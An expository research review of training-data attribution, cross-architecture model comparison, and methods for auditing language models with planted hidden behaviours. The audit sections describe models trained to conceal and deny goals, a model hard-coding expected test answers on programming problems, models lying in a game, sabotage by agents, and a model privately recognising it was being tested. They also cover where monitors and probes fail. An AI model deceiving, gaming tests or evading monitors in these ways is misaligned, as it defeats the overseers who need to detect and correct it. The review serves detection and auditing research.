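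The behaviour under study must also be differentiable, so a researcher cannot directly query whether a reply is manipulative, for example. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a workaround. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a second language model scores each one, and the researcher uses the scores to weight the gradients of the replies' log-probabilities. This works for any behaviour the second model can score, but the result depends on how that model scores it.

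Different tokenizers complicate comparisons even for output-only methods. A method that compares two models' logits token by token, such as the one in *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), requires both models to share a tokenizer. Researchers who need only the likelihood of a whole text can divide its total loss by its length in bytes. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 700 nats on a 1,000-byte text, but one model's tokenizer splits the text into 200 tokens and the other's splits it into 250. Their losses per token are 3.5 and 2.8 nats, but both have a loss of 0.7 nats (about 1.01 bits) per byte.

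Comparing models by their loss also requires access to their probabilities. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* began with the 1,100 most downloaded models that met its criteria, and 1,011 of them gave valid log-likelihoods. All of these were open models that produce text one token at a time, so none were diffusion language models.

Diffusion image generators have a training loss that measures how well they remove added noise, but researchers had to adapt attribution methods to work on them. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) lists methods that account for repeated denoising by using gradients of the denoising loss, the path the model takes while generating an image, or changes in its predictions. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, propose a score that applies to any variant of diffusion, although their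 estimator still depends on particular kinds of layer because it uses Kronecker-factored curvature. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, consider current attribution methods too unreliable for practical use.

### Staying accurate

A method can run without errors on a new design and still give wrong answers. A fair test would be to train two designs on the same random subsets of the same data, apply one attribution method to both, and compare the LDS. No one seems to have done this with a transformer and Mamba. No one seems to have tested any influence method by retraining on Mamba alone, or on a diffusion language model, either.

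The BIF comes closest to a comparison across architectures, because Kreer and colleagues checked it by retraining both a convolutional network and a transformer. It matched EK-FAC on the convolutional network and scored half as high on the transformer. The drop is discouraging, but it may have little to do with architecture, because the data, task, sampler settings and choice of weights also changed. The only retraining test on a partly recurrent language model used EK-FAC, and the effects were weak both there and on ordinary transformers.

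Other recent tests cover a wider range of models but not of architectures. Liu and colleagues used their dattri-LLM library on three transformers, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B. They removed one training sequence at a time, replayed the training run, and measured the change in loss on 64 other sequences. On GPT-2, estimates from a formula that accounts for the AdamW optimiser had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the measured changes.

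Scores for different methods on a single design vary so much that comparing numbers from separate papers would be uninformative. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times. In their test, TrackStar had an LDS of 0.184 and EK-FAC had 0.257. SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and approximates each, had 0.387, and MAGIC, which uses unrolled differentiation over the whole run, had 0.983.

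MAGIC might be the best reference for a new architecture, but if a developer releases only the final weights, it can attribute later fine-tuning but not the original training. A comparison between architectures would also need to account for noise in retraining. If two Mamba runs on identical data differ more than two transformer runs do, every attribution method will score lower on Mamba, however well it works.

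### Does data or architecture set the losses?

Plain loss is the easiest case for studying whether a result means the same thing in two architectures. If it does, a transformer and a Mamba model with the same loss on web text should also have similar losses on other texts.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints of Llama, GPT and Mamba models. For each training setup, they plotted the loss on one dataset against the loss on another and fitted the curve

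L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are estimates of the lowest losses that models trained on this data can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. They then changed one part of the setup, trained new models, and checked whether these fell on the same curve. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. Replacing Llama with Mamba barely moved it, and neither did changing the model's size, its context length or most optimiser settings.

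They also compared individual pairs of models after about 8 billion tokens of training. The test losses below are for the correct answers to benchmark questions. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions.

| Training data | Model | Mean loss, general text | Mean test loss | ARC-Easy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba, 421M | 3.63 | 3.88 | 5.27 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama, 417M | 3.58 | 4.04 | 5.73 |
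| The Pile | Mamba, 421M | 3.41 | 4.70 | 6.07 |
| The Pile | Llama, 417M | 3.41 | 4.68 | 5.96 |
| C4 | Mamba, 421M | 3.61 | 4.75 | 6.34 |
| C4 | Llama, 417M | 3.58 | 4.78 | 6.25 |

Changing the data moved the mean test loss by as much as 0.87, and changing the architecture moved it by at most 0.16. But architecture can matter more on a particular task. On ARC-Easy, the losses of the two models trained on FineWeb-Edu differ by 0.46, although the models have the same loss on held-out FineWeb-Edu text. That difference is nearly as large as the biggest effect of data on Llama's loss on the same task (0.52).

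Smaller design choices may matter more than the choice between attention and a recurrent memory. Some Llama models from another group fell well off the expected curve despite having the same training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect this is because those models used the same weights to read and predict tokens, but they did not test it. Their own models had contexts of at most about 3,000 tokens, and architecture affects performance most clearly on long inputs.

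Different architectures may learn very similar representations from the same data, but this is an open question. Average loss curves cannot settle it because they hide rare behaviour.

### A map of a thousand models

Comparing losses text by text gives more detail than comparing averages. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* describes each model by a list of its log-likelihoods on 10,000 short texts from the Pile. The distance between two lists approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models.

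To see why, let d(x) be the log-likelihood of text x under model i minus its log-likelihood under model j. The divergence is the average of d over texts that model i would write, E[d]. Model j's probability for a text is model i's multiplied by e^(−d), and model j's probabilities have to add up to 1, so

E[e^(−d)] = 1

When d is small, e^(−d) is close to 1 − d + d²/2. Substituting this gives E[d] ≈ E[d²]/2. E[d] is then much smaller than the typical size of d, so E[d²] is almost the variance of d. The divergence is therefore about half the variance of the difference in log-likelihood. If both models are also close to the distribution that the texts came from, those texts can replace texts generated by model i.

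This saves a great deal of work. The 1,018 models form 517,653 pairs, but each model only has to score the texts once, and none has to generate text.

The map mostly groups models by family, but models in a family usually share both architecture and data, so the grouping does not separate the effects of the two. DeepSeek's models are more informative. Its 7-billion-parameter base model is an ordinary dense transformer, but the nearest neighbour is the company's 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts base model, at an estimated distance of 0.194 bits per byte. The dense model's own chat version is almost twice as far away, at 0.364. Fine-tuning for chat apparently changed the dense model's predictions more than a different architecture did, presumably because the two base models learned from similar data.

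The larger distances are hard to take literally. CodeGemma-2B's nearest neighbour is 2.455 bits per byte away, although a good language model needs only about one bit per byte to encode ordinary text. The models are probably too far apart for the approximation to hold. If so, the distance is useful for ranking neighbours but not for estimating the divergence between them.

The researchers also clipped the lowest 2% of log-likelihoods so that a few extremely improbable texts would not dominate the distances. This is sensible for mapping model families, but an auditor might prefer to start with those values, because a text that is ordinary under one model and almost impossible under another is a good clue to an unusual difference between them.

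### Influence from one model to another

Raw influence scores and estimated LLCs both depend on how a network represents its function, so they are not comparable across architectures. It is better to check whether influence scores from one model predict what happens when someone retrains the other.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) used TRAK scores from small ResNets to predict the losses of a much larger ResNet retrained on subsets of ImageNet. The larger model's own scores had a linear datamodeling score (LDS, the correlation between predicted and actual losses) of 0.21. Scores from models up to 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of at least 0.19. The small models' scores were almost as accurate as the large model's, but there was little accuracy to lose, because even the large model's scores predicted its own retraining poorly.

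They also trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets and checked whether the datasets that gave small models a low loss did the same for a model with 760 million parameters. The losses of models with 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less computation, generally matched the large model's pattern closely, even on some tests where the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing. For models that used 370 times less computation, the match was still close on four of the six test sets but weaker on the two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

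Using small models to choose training data for the large one was harder. The chosen data always worked better than random data, but the benefit began to shrink once the small model used about a quarter of the large one's computation. Differences in model size therefore matter more for some uses of influence than for others.

All of these comparisons varied the model's scale and kept its architecture nearly fixed. Nobody seems to have used influence scores from a transformer to predict how Mamba would respond to retraining. The scores might transfer well because the two architectures have similar average losses, but that is a guess.

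### Moving tools that look inside

Researchers have adapted internals-based tools to new architectures more often than the argument for black-box methods suggests, though each adaptation took extra work. *Towards Universality* (2024) reports that Mamba continues repeated sequences using a mechanism similar to a transformer's induction circuit, with slight differences in implementation. Finding this required a new circuit analysis because Mamba has no attention heads to delete.

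Sparse autoencoders are easier to apply to a new architecture if it still passes vectors from layer to layer. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, could download an autoencoder for Pythia-70M but had to train their own for Mamba-130M. For each Mamba feature, they then looked for the Pythia feature that fired on the most similar set of tokens. They measured similarity as the number of tokens on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.

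The paper classed 99.98% of Mamba's features as aligned, where a feature counted as aligned if its best overlap with a feature in the other model was above 0.35. The highest overlap was 0.41. The cut-off was based on the observed scores, and there was no chance baseline. Two unrelated features that each fired on 55% of tokens would have an overlap of about 0.38. Autoencoder features should fire much less often than that, which counts against chance as the explanation, but it would also be odd for nearly all genuine matches to fall between 0.35 and 0.41. The result is weak evidence that the two models share features.

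The size of activations can be a misleading guide to their importance when comparing architectures. According to *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), the groups of activations that matter most in Mamba have much smaller average values than those in a transformer but a similar total effect on the output. Someone who ranked the groups by size across the two models would wrongly conclude that Mamba's matter little.

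In recurrent models such as Gated DeltaNet, each token adds a matrix to the memory, formed by multiplying one vector by another. An ordinary autoencoder produces vectors, which cannot directly replace this matrix. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, built an autoencoder whose features are matrices of the same form. To test a feature, Young replaced the model's own update with it and measured how far the final token probabilities moved from those of the unmodified model.

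The feature did less damage than deleting the update at 92.4% of 4,851 positions in a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, and at 88.1% of positions in Mamba-2. Deletion is an easy standard to beat, and the margin varied by layer. Deletion typically changed the probabilities 2.7 times as much as the feature did in layer 9, but only about 1.4 times as much in layers 1 and 17. In a larger Qwen model, the features did no better than chance, and fewer than 1% of them reappeared when Young retrained the autoencoder with a different random seed.

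Crosscoders compare two models directly by learning one set of features that reconstructs the activations of both, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained one on a small dense transformer and a small mixture-of-experts model. The standard version labelled many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost unrelated. The researchers fixed part of the problem by forcing some features to be shared. The recommended penalty on those features, 0.1 to 0.2 times the penalty on the rest, worked badly, and they needed a ratio of about 0.7. The final crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance in the activations, but some features it labelled as shared still had opposite directions in the two models.

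*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) has the most useful results. It compares Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. Because crosscoders tend to find shared features, it reserves part of the dictionary for each model. All four models are transformers, so "cross-architecture" here means different model families and, for GPT-OSS, a mixture of experts.

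Moving a behaviour between the two models tested whether the shared features meant the same thing in both. A direction that made Llama flatter the user was translated through the shared features and added to Qwen's activations. Qwen then flattered the user in much the same way. This tests shared meaning more strictly than checking that two loss curves agree, because the translated direction had to produce the right behaviour in a model it did not come from.

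The crosscoder also found a feature in Qwen that controlled how closely the model's answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in GPT-OSS that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. The researchers had expected something like the first but not the second. However, most features the crosscoder assigned to only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Some findings also depended on the training run. For instance, a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four of five runs.

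Each comparison required training a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations, and the researchers first had to match up the models' tokens because the models split text differently. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* needed no training and only about 10 megabytes of text per model. But its distances don't show what differs between two models, and they would probably miss a copyright refusal, which is unlikely to affect the probability a model assigns to ordinary web text.

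## Audits of models with planted hidden behaviour

Nobody knew in advance that GPT-OSS had a feature for copyright refusals, so nobody can tell how many other differences the crosscoder missed. Researchers avoid this problem by testing detection methods on model organisms, which are models they have trained to behave in a known way and usually to deny it. An auditor who does not know the behaviour tries to find it, and the researchers compare the auditor's answer with what they planted.

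### Planting a behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others, such as slightly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only on certain subjects. The researchers made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all.

Half of the models learned from 3,000 chats that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. During the audits, instructions at the start of each conversation identified every model as PRISM-4.

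Many of the models admitted to their planted behaviour when the researchers asked about it, which a model that was hiding something would presumably not do. The researchers therefore trained them again, some only on replies that did not reveal the behaviour and others with a method called KTO, which also uses the confessions as examples of what not to write. The models trained with KTO confessed less often.

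A planted behaviour can be too easy to find. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The training data for an early version included no unrelated chat, which biased the model's activations towards the word and made internals-based tools look unrealistically good. The researchers then added ten times as much unrelated chat.

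A good test also needs some models with nothing to find. Kocher and colleagues describe an earlier auditing game with five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark's success rates do not measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model.

### Subtracting one model from another

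Diff Mining, the method that Kocher and colleagues use to compare two models' logits, needs no guess about what the finetuned model is hiding. With their recommended settings, it has five steps:

1. Run the finetuned model and its base model on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 passages of ordinary web text.
2. At each of these 30,000 positions, subtract the base model's logit from the finetuned model's logit for every token in the vocabulary.
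3. Record the 100 tokens with the largest increases.
4. Count how often each token was among those 100, and keep the 100 tokens with the highest counts.
5. Read the final list, or give it to a language model that is investigating.

Suppose a model has learned from documents about baking cakes. With made-up numbers, the comparison after "The train to" might look like this:

| Next token | Base model | Finetuned model | Change in log-probability |
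|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| the | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| cake | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 | 4.61 |

"Cake" has by far the largest increase, although the finetuned model would still write it only once in 100,000 attempts. The effect on the loss is even harder to notice, because taking the extra probability from other tokens raises the loss on the actual next token by only about 0.00001 nats.

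The table shows log-probabilities instead of logits, but the ranking is the same. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a number that is the same for every token at that position. The difference between two models' log-probabilities is therefore the difference between their logits, shifted by the same amount for every token. An auditor can use either, as long as the figures cover the whole vocabulary, because a service that returns only the 20 most probable tokens would leave out "cake".

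One jump like this could be noise, so the method counts how often each token is in the top 100 across many positions. If the vocabulary had 128,000 tokens and the boosts were random, each token would be in the top 100 at about 23 of the 30,000 positions. Random boosts would not explain a token that is there several thousand times.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), an internals-based method. ADL averages the difference between the two models' activations on ordinary text, translates that average into tokens, and uses it to steer the finetuned model's writing. They varied how much ordinary pretraining text they mixed into the finetuning data, from none to twice the amount of text on the planted subject. One language model judged how many of the listed tokens were relevant. Another, GPT-5, used the list while questioning both models and then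 guessed what the finetuning had been about.

Diff Mining did better on both measures at every mixture, probably because ADL depends on a difference strong enough to survive averaging, while Diff Mining can use small changes among very unlikely tokens. But even in the most diluted mixture, a third of the text was about the planted subject. In a developer's real training data, the examples that cause a bad behaviour might make up a far smaller share.

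### Fifty-two concealed biases

A tougher test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false claims about reward models, the models that score replies during training. One claim was that reward models score recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training had taught the model to hide what it had learned. Diff Mining, run once on ordinary text, found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims.

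| Rank | Token | Planted claim about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Kotlin | They penalise nullable types in Kotlin code |
| 8 | chocolate | They prefer recipes that include chocolate |
| 11 | atomic | They prefer replies that give an element's atomic number |
| 12 | decimal | They prefer numbers with at least one decimal place |
| 24 | math | They prefer replies that reassure the user that maths can be difficult |

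This is impressive for a method that did not question the model. In the original version of this game, played by humans, one of the four teams failed to find the hidden objective. But the tokens identify only topics, not objectives. An auditor who reads "Kotlin" does not learn that the bias concerns nullable types, whether the model has learned that they raise or lower the score, or whether it acts on that belief. "Decimal" comes closer to identifying an objective. The four highest-ranked tokens were all forms of "AI", which suggests the common subject of the biases but not a plan to exploit them.

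Some of the matches may also be due to chance. The 52 biases cover programming, cooking, chemistry, poetry and many other topics, so a list of 100 tokens from an unrelated finetune might match a few of them. This makes "Math" and "Tech" weak evidence, but "atomic" alongside "aluminum", "silicon" and "calcium" is hard to explain by chance. A useful control would be to count how many biases the same reader matches to a list from a model without them.

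The results also depend on the kind of text used. Spanish or multilingual text brought up words for colours, which fit a bias about colour words in Spanish replies. School maths problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor may have to try the right kind of text, but does not need to find the exact prompt that sets off a behaviour.

The list can also reflect the formatting of the training documents. In another test, Kocher and colleagues grouped boosted tokens that tended to rise together. The model had learned false facts about cakes and comments in Python code. One group was about baking, in English and Chinese, and another was about code. A third was nearly all capital letters, apparently because the documents had headings in capitals. The capitals reflected a real difference between the models, but not one an auditor would care about.

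Diff Mining needs complete logits from both the finetuned model and its base model, which must share a tokenizer. It does not depend on their architecture. The subtraction cancels anything the base model already does, so a behaviour learned in pretraining would not appear. Outsiders can rarely get this access to a company's closed models, though the company itself could compare any two versions.

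### Sampled text against activations

Diff Mining uses only model outputs, and it beat a method that uses internals. However, most audits that report a win for "black-box" methods tested tools that use the text a model writes and ignore the probabilities behind it, so their results are not evidence for likelihood methods.

Cywiński and colleagues made three kinds of secret-keeping model. One hinted at a secret word. Another followed instructions written in Base64, a simple encoding, without revealing them. The third answered as though it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. A smaller language model then tried to guess each secret, with or without tools.

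The best tools, prefilling and user sampling, were simple. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In user sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message, because its training to keep the secret may affect only its own replies. On prompts that asked for the secret directly, these tools succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instructions and the user's gender, although a blind guess at the gender would be right half the time.

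Internals-based tools, including the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, also helped in those two settings, but less. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the tokens they would predict. Almost no method revealed the secret word when the auditor asked for it directly. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse without recalling the word, in which case the activations contain little information about it.

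The internals-based tools did better in most settings when the models had to use their secrets to answer ordinary questions. The same tools gave the auditor little or no help when applied to the original models, so the useful information came from the finetuning.

Prefilling is close to a likelihood method, because the researchers had the model continue with its most probable tokens. A likelihood probe could compare the probabilities of "female" and "male" after the same opening, which might reveal the secret even if the model's most probable continuation were a refusal.

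AuditBench is a broader test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as an investigator, chatted with each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It did this 16 times for each model and each extra tool.

| Extra tool | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
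| Prefilling, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. Steering towards honesty, an internals-based tool, adds a vector to the activations. It hurt the audits because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

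The five internals-based tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on the corresponding chat-trained models, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on the models with KTO training.

Results varied much more in individual cases. On a document-trained model that was sceptical about regulating AI, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle (a language model trained to describe another model's activations) and 15 with the best text tools. Another behaviour was praising everything that Anthropic's researchers wrote. No internals-based tool helped to find it, but user sampling exposed it in 15 and 14 of 16 runs on two of the models, because those models wrote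 messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

Part of the text tools' advantage probably came from their inputs. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle all read activations from 50 generic prompts. The second model wrote varied prompts and could take hints from the investigator. Without that model, the text tools did no better than chat. A fairer comparison would also run the internals-based tools on the varied prompts, particularly for a behaviour that appears only with users from Anthropic.

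The investigator also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could look informative on their own without improving the investigation. The ranking of the tools might have been different with a more capable investigator.

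The hardest models to audit were trained on chats and with KTO. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Diff Mining's audit of the 52 biases may have been easier, because Sheshadri and colleagues based their document training on the original version of the model it audited, and document-trained models were generally easier to audit. Testing Diff Mining on the hardest AuditBench models would show whether it works when the training data never describe the behaviour.

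A newer internals-based tool has done better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. On an automated benchmark that asks agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with these descriptions beat the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. AuditBench's ranking therefore reflects the tools of early 2026, not internals-based methods in general.

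### Probes against readers

Other researchers have tried to detect individual lies, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) asked models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to argue for either the right or the wrong answer to a question. Probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but they were right 70 to 80% of the time on larger ones and over 90% of the time on versions trained to reason. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judged the same arguments for comparison, and GPT-4o was usually 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o-mini.

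The study describes probes as competitive with such judges, but this test has little to do with hidden aims. The researchers had asked for the false arguments, and an argument counted as "deceptive" simply because it supported the wrong answer. A judge could therefore succeed by knowing the right answer, and a probe could succeed by detecting that the model knew it.

Probes also transfer poorly between kinds of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained each probe on a pair of instructions, one honest and one dishonest, followed by the same factual statements. They then measured the probes' AUC on ten datasets of deceptive and honest replies. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random deceptive reply higher than a random honest one.

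| Choice of probe | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after seeing the results | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the best probes using the same data they scored them on. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it was the best again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe's AUC was 0.374, worse than guessing. Probes trained on examples from the dataset they were tested on reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations evidently contained the information, but a probe trained on a different kind of lie did not detect it.

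The study includes no text judge or likelihood baseline, so it does not favour either side. It does show that an auditor needs to know in advance which kind of behaviour to look for to use a probe well. An auditor who expects a model to conceal its abilities may need a different probe from one who expects it to flatter its employer.

Labels on internal features can mislead as well. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had 38 models play a game where lying about a secret role helped them win, and every model lied at least once. In the models whose internals they examined, most features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during the lies. Turning similar features up or down did not stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying. Each model played only 2 to 30 games, and the labels may be more at fault than the features. In another test, unlabelled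 features did separate insider trading from refusals, but the most useful ones concerned trades and market regulation, so they may have reflected what the replies were about.

### When the model's own probabilities do as well

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative comparison, which includes a text monitor, a likelihood method and a probe. The researchers collected about 163,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that contradicted a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation. They trained several kinds of probe on activations from these transcripts. The more powerful kinds combined information from many layers and tokens.

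The researchers first tested the probes on AI agents doing computer tasks. In some runs, they also told the agent to do a harmful task that the user had not asked for. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored the activations on the answers "Yes" and "No". They compared the probes with language-model monitors that read the agent's actions but not its private reasoning.

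| Test | Best probe or main probe | Output-only rival |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tasks in SHADE-Arena | AUC 0.987 | 0.977, text monitor |
| Hidden tasks in BashArena | AUC 0.980 | 0.976, text monitor |
| Denials of hidden goals, median of eight models | AUC 0.908 | 0.913, model's own probabilities |

AUC averages over all thresholds, but a monitor that runs all day has to keep false alarms rare, so the small gaps in the first two rows can hide larger differences at the thresholds it would use. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe on one large Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the text monitor. The probe also needed far less compute to run.

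Three limitations weaken this result somewhat. The agents were told to sabotage, so the test does not show that probes catch sabotage a model starts by itself. The researchers set each threshold on the test data. Some commercial models did badly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests, so the probes were not compared with the strongest possible monitors.

The last row is more relevant to methods based on loss. Each of the eight models had a hidden goal and had learned to deny it. The researchers asked each model about that goal and about goals it did not have, so a denial such as "No, I have no such goal" could be a lie from one model and the truth from another. With the private reasoning removed, a text monitor had no evidence to tell them apart.

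In the likelihood method, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the log-probability of "Yes", which denies lying, from that of "No", which admits it. They call this score the self-report logit. Suppose that after an honest denial a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.999 and "No" a probability of 0.001. The score is ln(0.001/0.999), or −6.9. If the probabilities after a lie are 0.97 and 0.03, the score is −3.5. An auditor who samples the answer would nearly always read "Yes" in both cases, but the scores are easy to tell apart.

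This simple score did as well as the probe on the median model. It was also nearly perfect on larger Qwen models in another test, where a leaked answer key had changed the model's answer to a question it could otherwise answer reliably. Claims that only internals can expose lies of this kind are therefore too strong, because access to the model's probabilities can also expose them, even though monitors that only read text cannot.

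The probes still beat the self-report logit on both sets of agent tasks and on some of the smaller models in the answer-key test. For the hidden-goal test, the researchers kept only the lies that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged and the honest denials it had not flagged, so both methods might do worse on less clear-cut replies.

### What leaves a trace

These audits give some idea of which parts of a deception show up in a model's probabilities. A topic that dominated the finetuning data is the easiest to find, because training on it makes related tokens more likely nearly everywhere, even in sentences about something else.

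Frequent behaviour is nearly as easy to detect. In AuditBench, chat alone reliably exposed flattery and self-promotion. Suppose a planted habit changes the average loss on matched replies by 0.1 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. A hundred prompts reduce the standard error to 0.05, which is enough to notice the habit. The auditor still has to think of comparing a flattering reply with a plain one.

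A behaviour that needs a trigger may leave much less trace. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers who asked about renting computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. For users on the free tier, a penalty during training kept the model's probabilities close to those of the original model. The probe caught 94% of the false denials, with 2% false alarms, when the instructions described a business customer, but it caught only 2% of the denials when they described a free user. Auditors who look at a model's internals therefore still have to choose the right input.

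Diff Mining might do better here, though this is a guess. The usual penalty of this kind, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, weights each change by the token's probability. Raising the probability of "cake" from 0.0000001 to 0.00001 would add less than 0.0001 nats to the penalty, so training could leave many such changes in place. Running Diff Mining on free-tier prompts would show whether words about chip rental had become slightly more likely. A trainer who knew about the method could also penalise those small changes.

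The intent behind a correct answer is the hardest thing to audit. A model may answer correctly because it is honest or because it is trying to earn trust, and if its probabilities are the same either way, no likelihood method can separate the two. The probes in *Telling FIBS* would not help either, because they are designed to detect statements that the model takes to be false. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude deceptive intent and true but misleading statements.

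Other internals-based methods have come a little closer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where activations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested but had not written this down, and they checked these findings with other methods. An auditor would want to know about this before trusting the model's answers, although a model can recognise a test without behaving well because of it.

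This kind of evidence may matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations. The trend's effect on likelihood methods is less clear. The self-report logit does not need written reasoning, but it works only if the model's answer about its own honesty shifts when it lies, and training could presumably weaken that shift.

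### The missing contestants

None of these audits used the Bayesian influence function, the local learning coefficient (LLC) or susceptibilities, so they give no direct evidence about whether loss-response methods can detect deception. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and training data, which would make some tests of these methods fairly easy to set up.

A researcher could test influence functions by taking a reply that shows a planted behaviour and ranking the training chats by their influence on it. Half of the 6,000 chats used to plant each behaviour demonstrate it, so picking chats at random would be right about 50% of the time. Success would show that the method can explain a behaviour someone has already seen, but not that it can find an unknown one, because the researcher has to start with a reply that shows the behaviour.

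Using the LLC would require a different comparison, because any finetuning can change the shape of the loss. A researcher could train one copy of Llama on the 6,000 chats and another on 6,000 ordinary ones, repeat this with several random seeds, and check whether the LLC estimates differ more between the two datasets than between seeds. AuditBench models also went through two stages of training on different data, so the estimate could depend on which stage's data the researcher uses to measure the loss.

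Researchers could use susceptibilities to compare how each attention head responds to text about a planted subject before and after finetuning. To count as detection, the test would have to start from ordinary text, with the planted subject unknown, and produce a list that an investigator could act on. Diff Mining is an obvious baseline, and it only requires running each of the two models over the text once.
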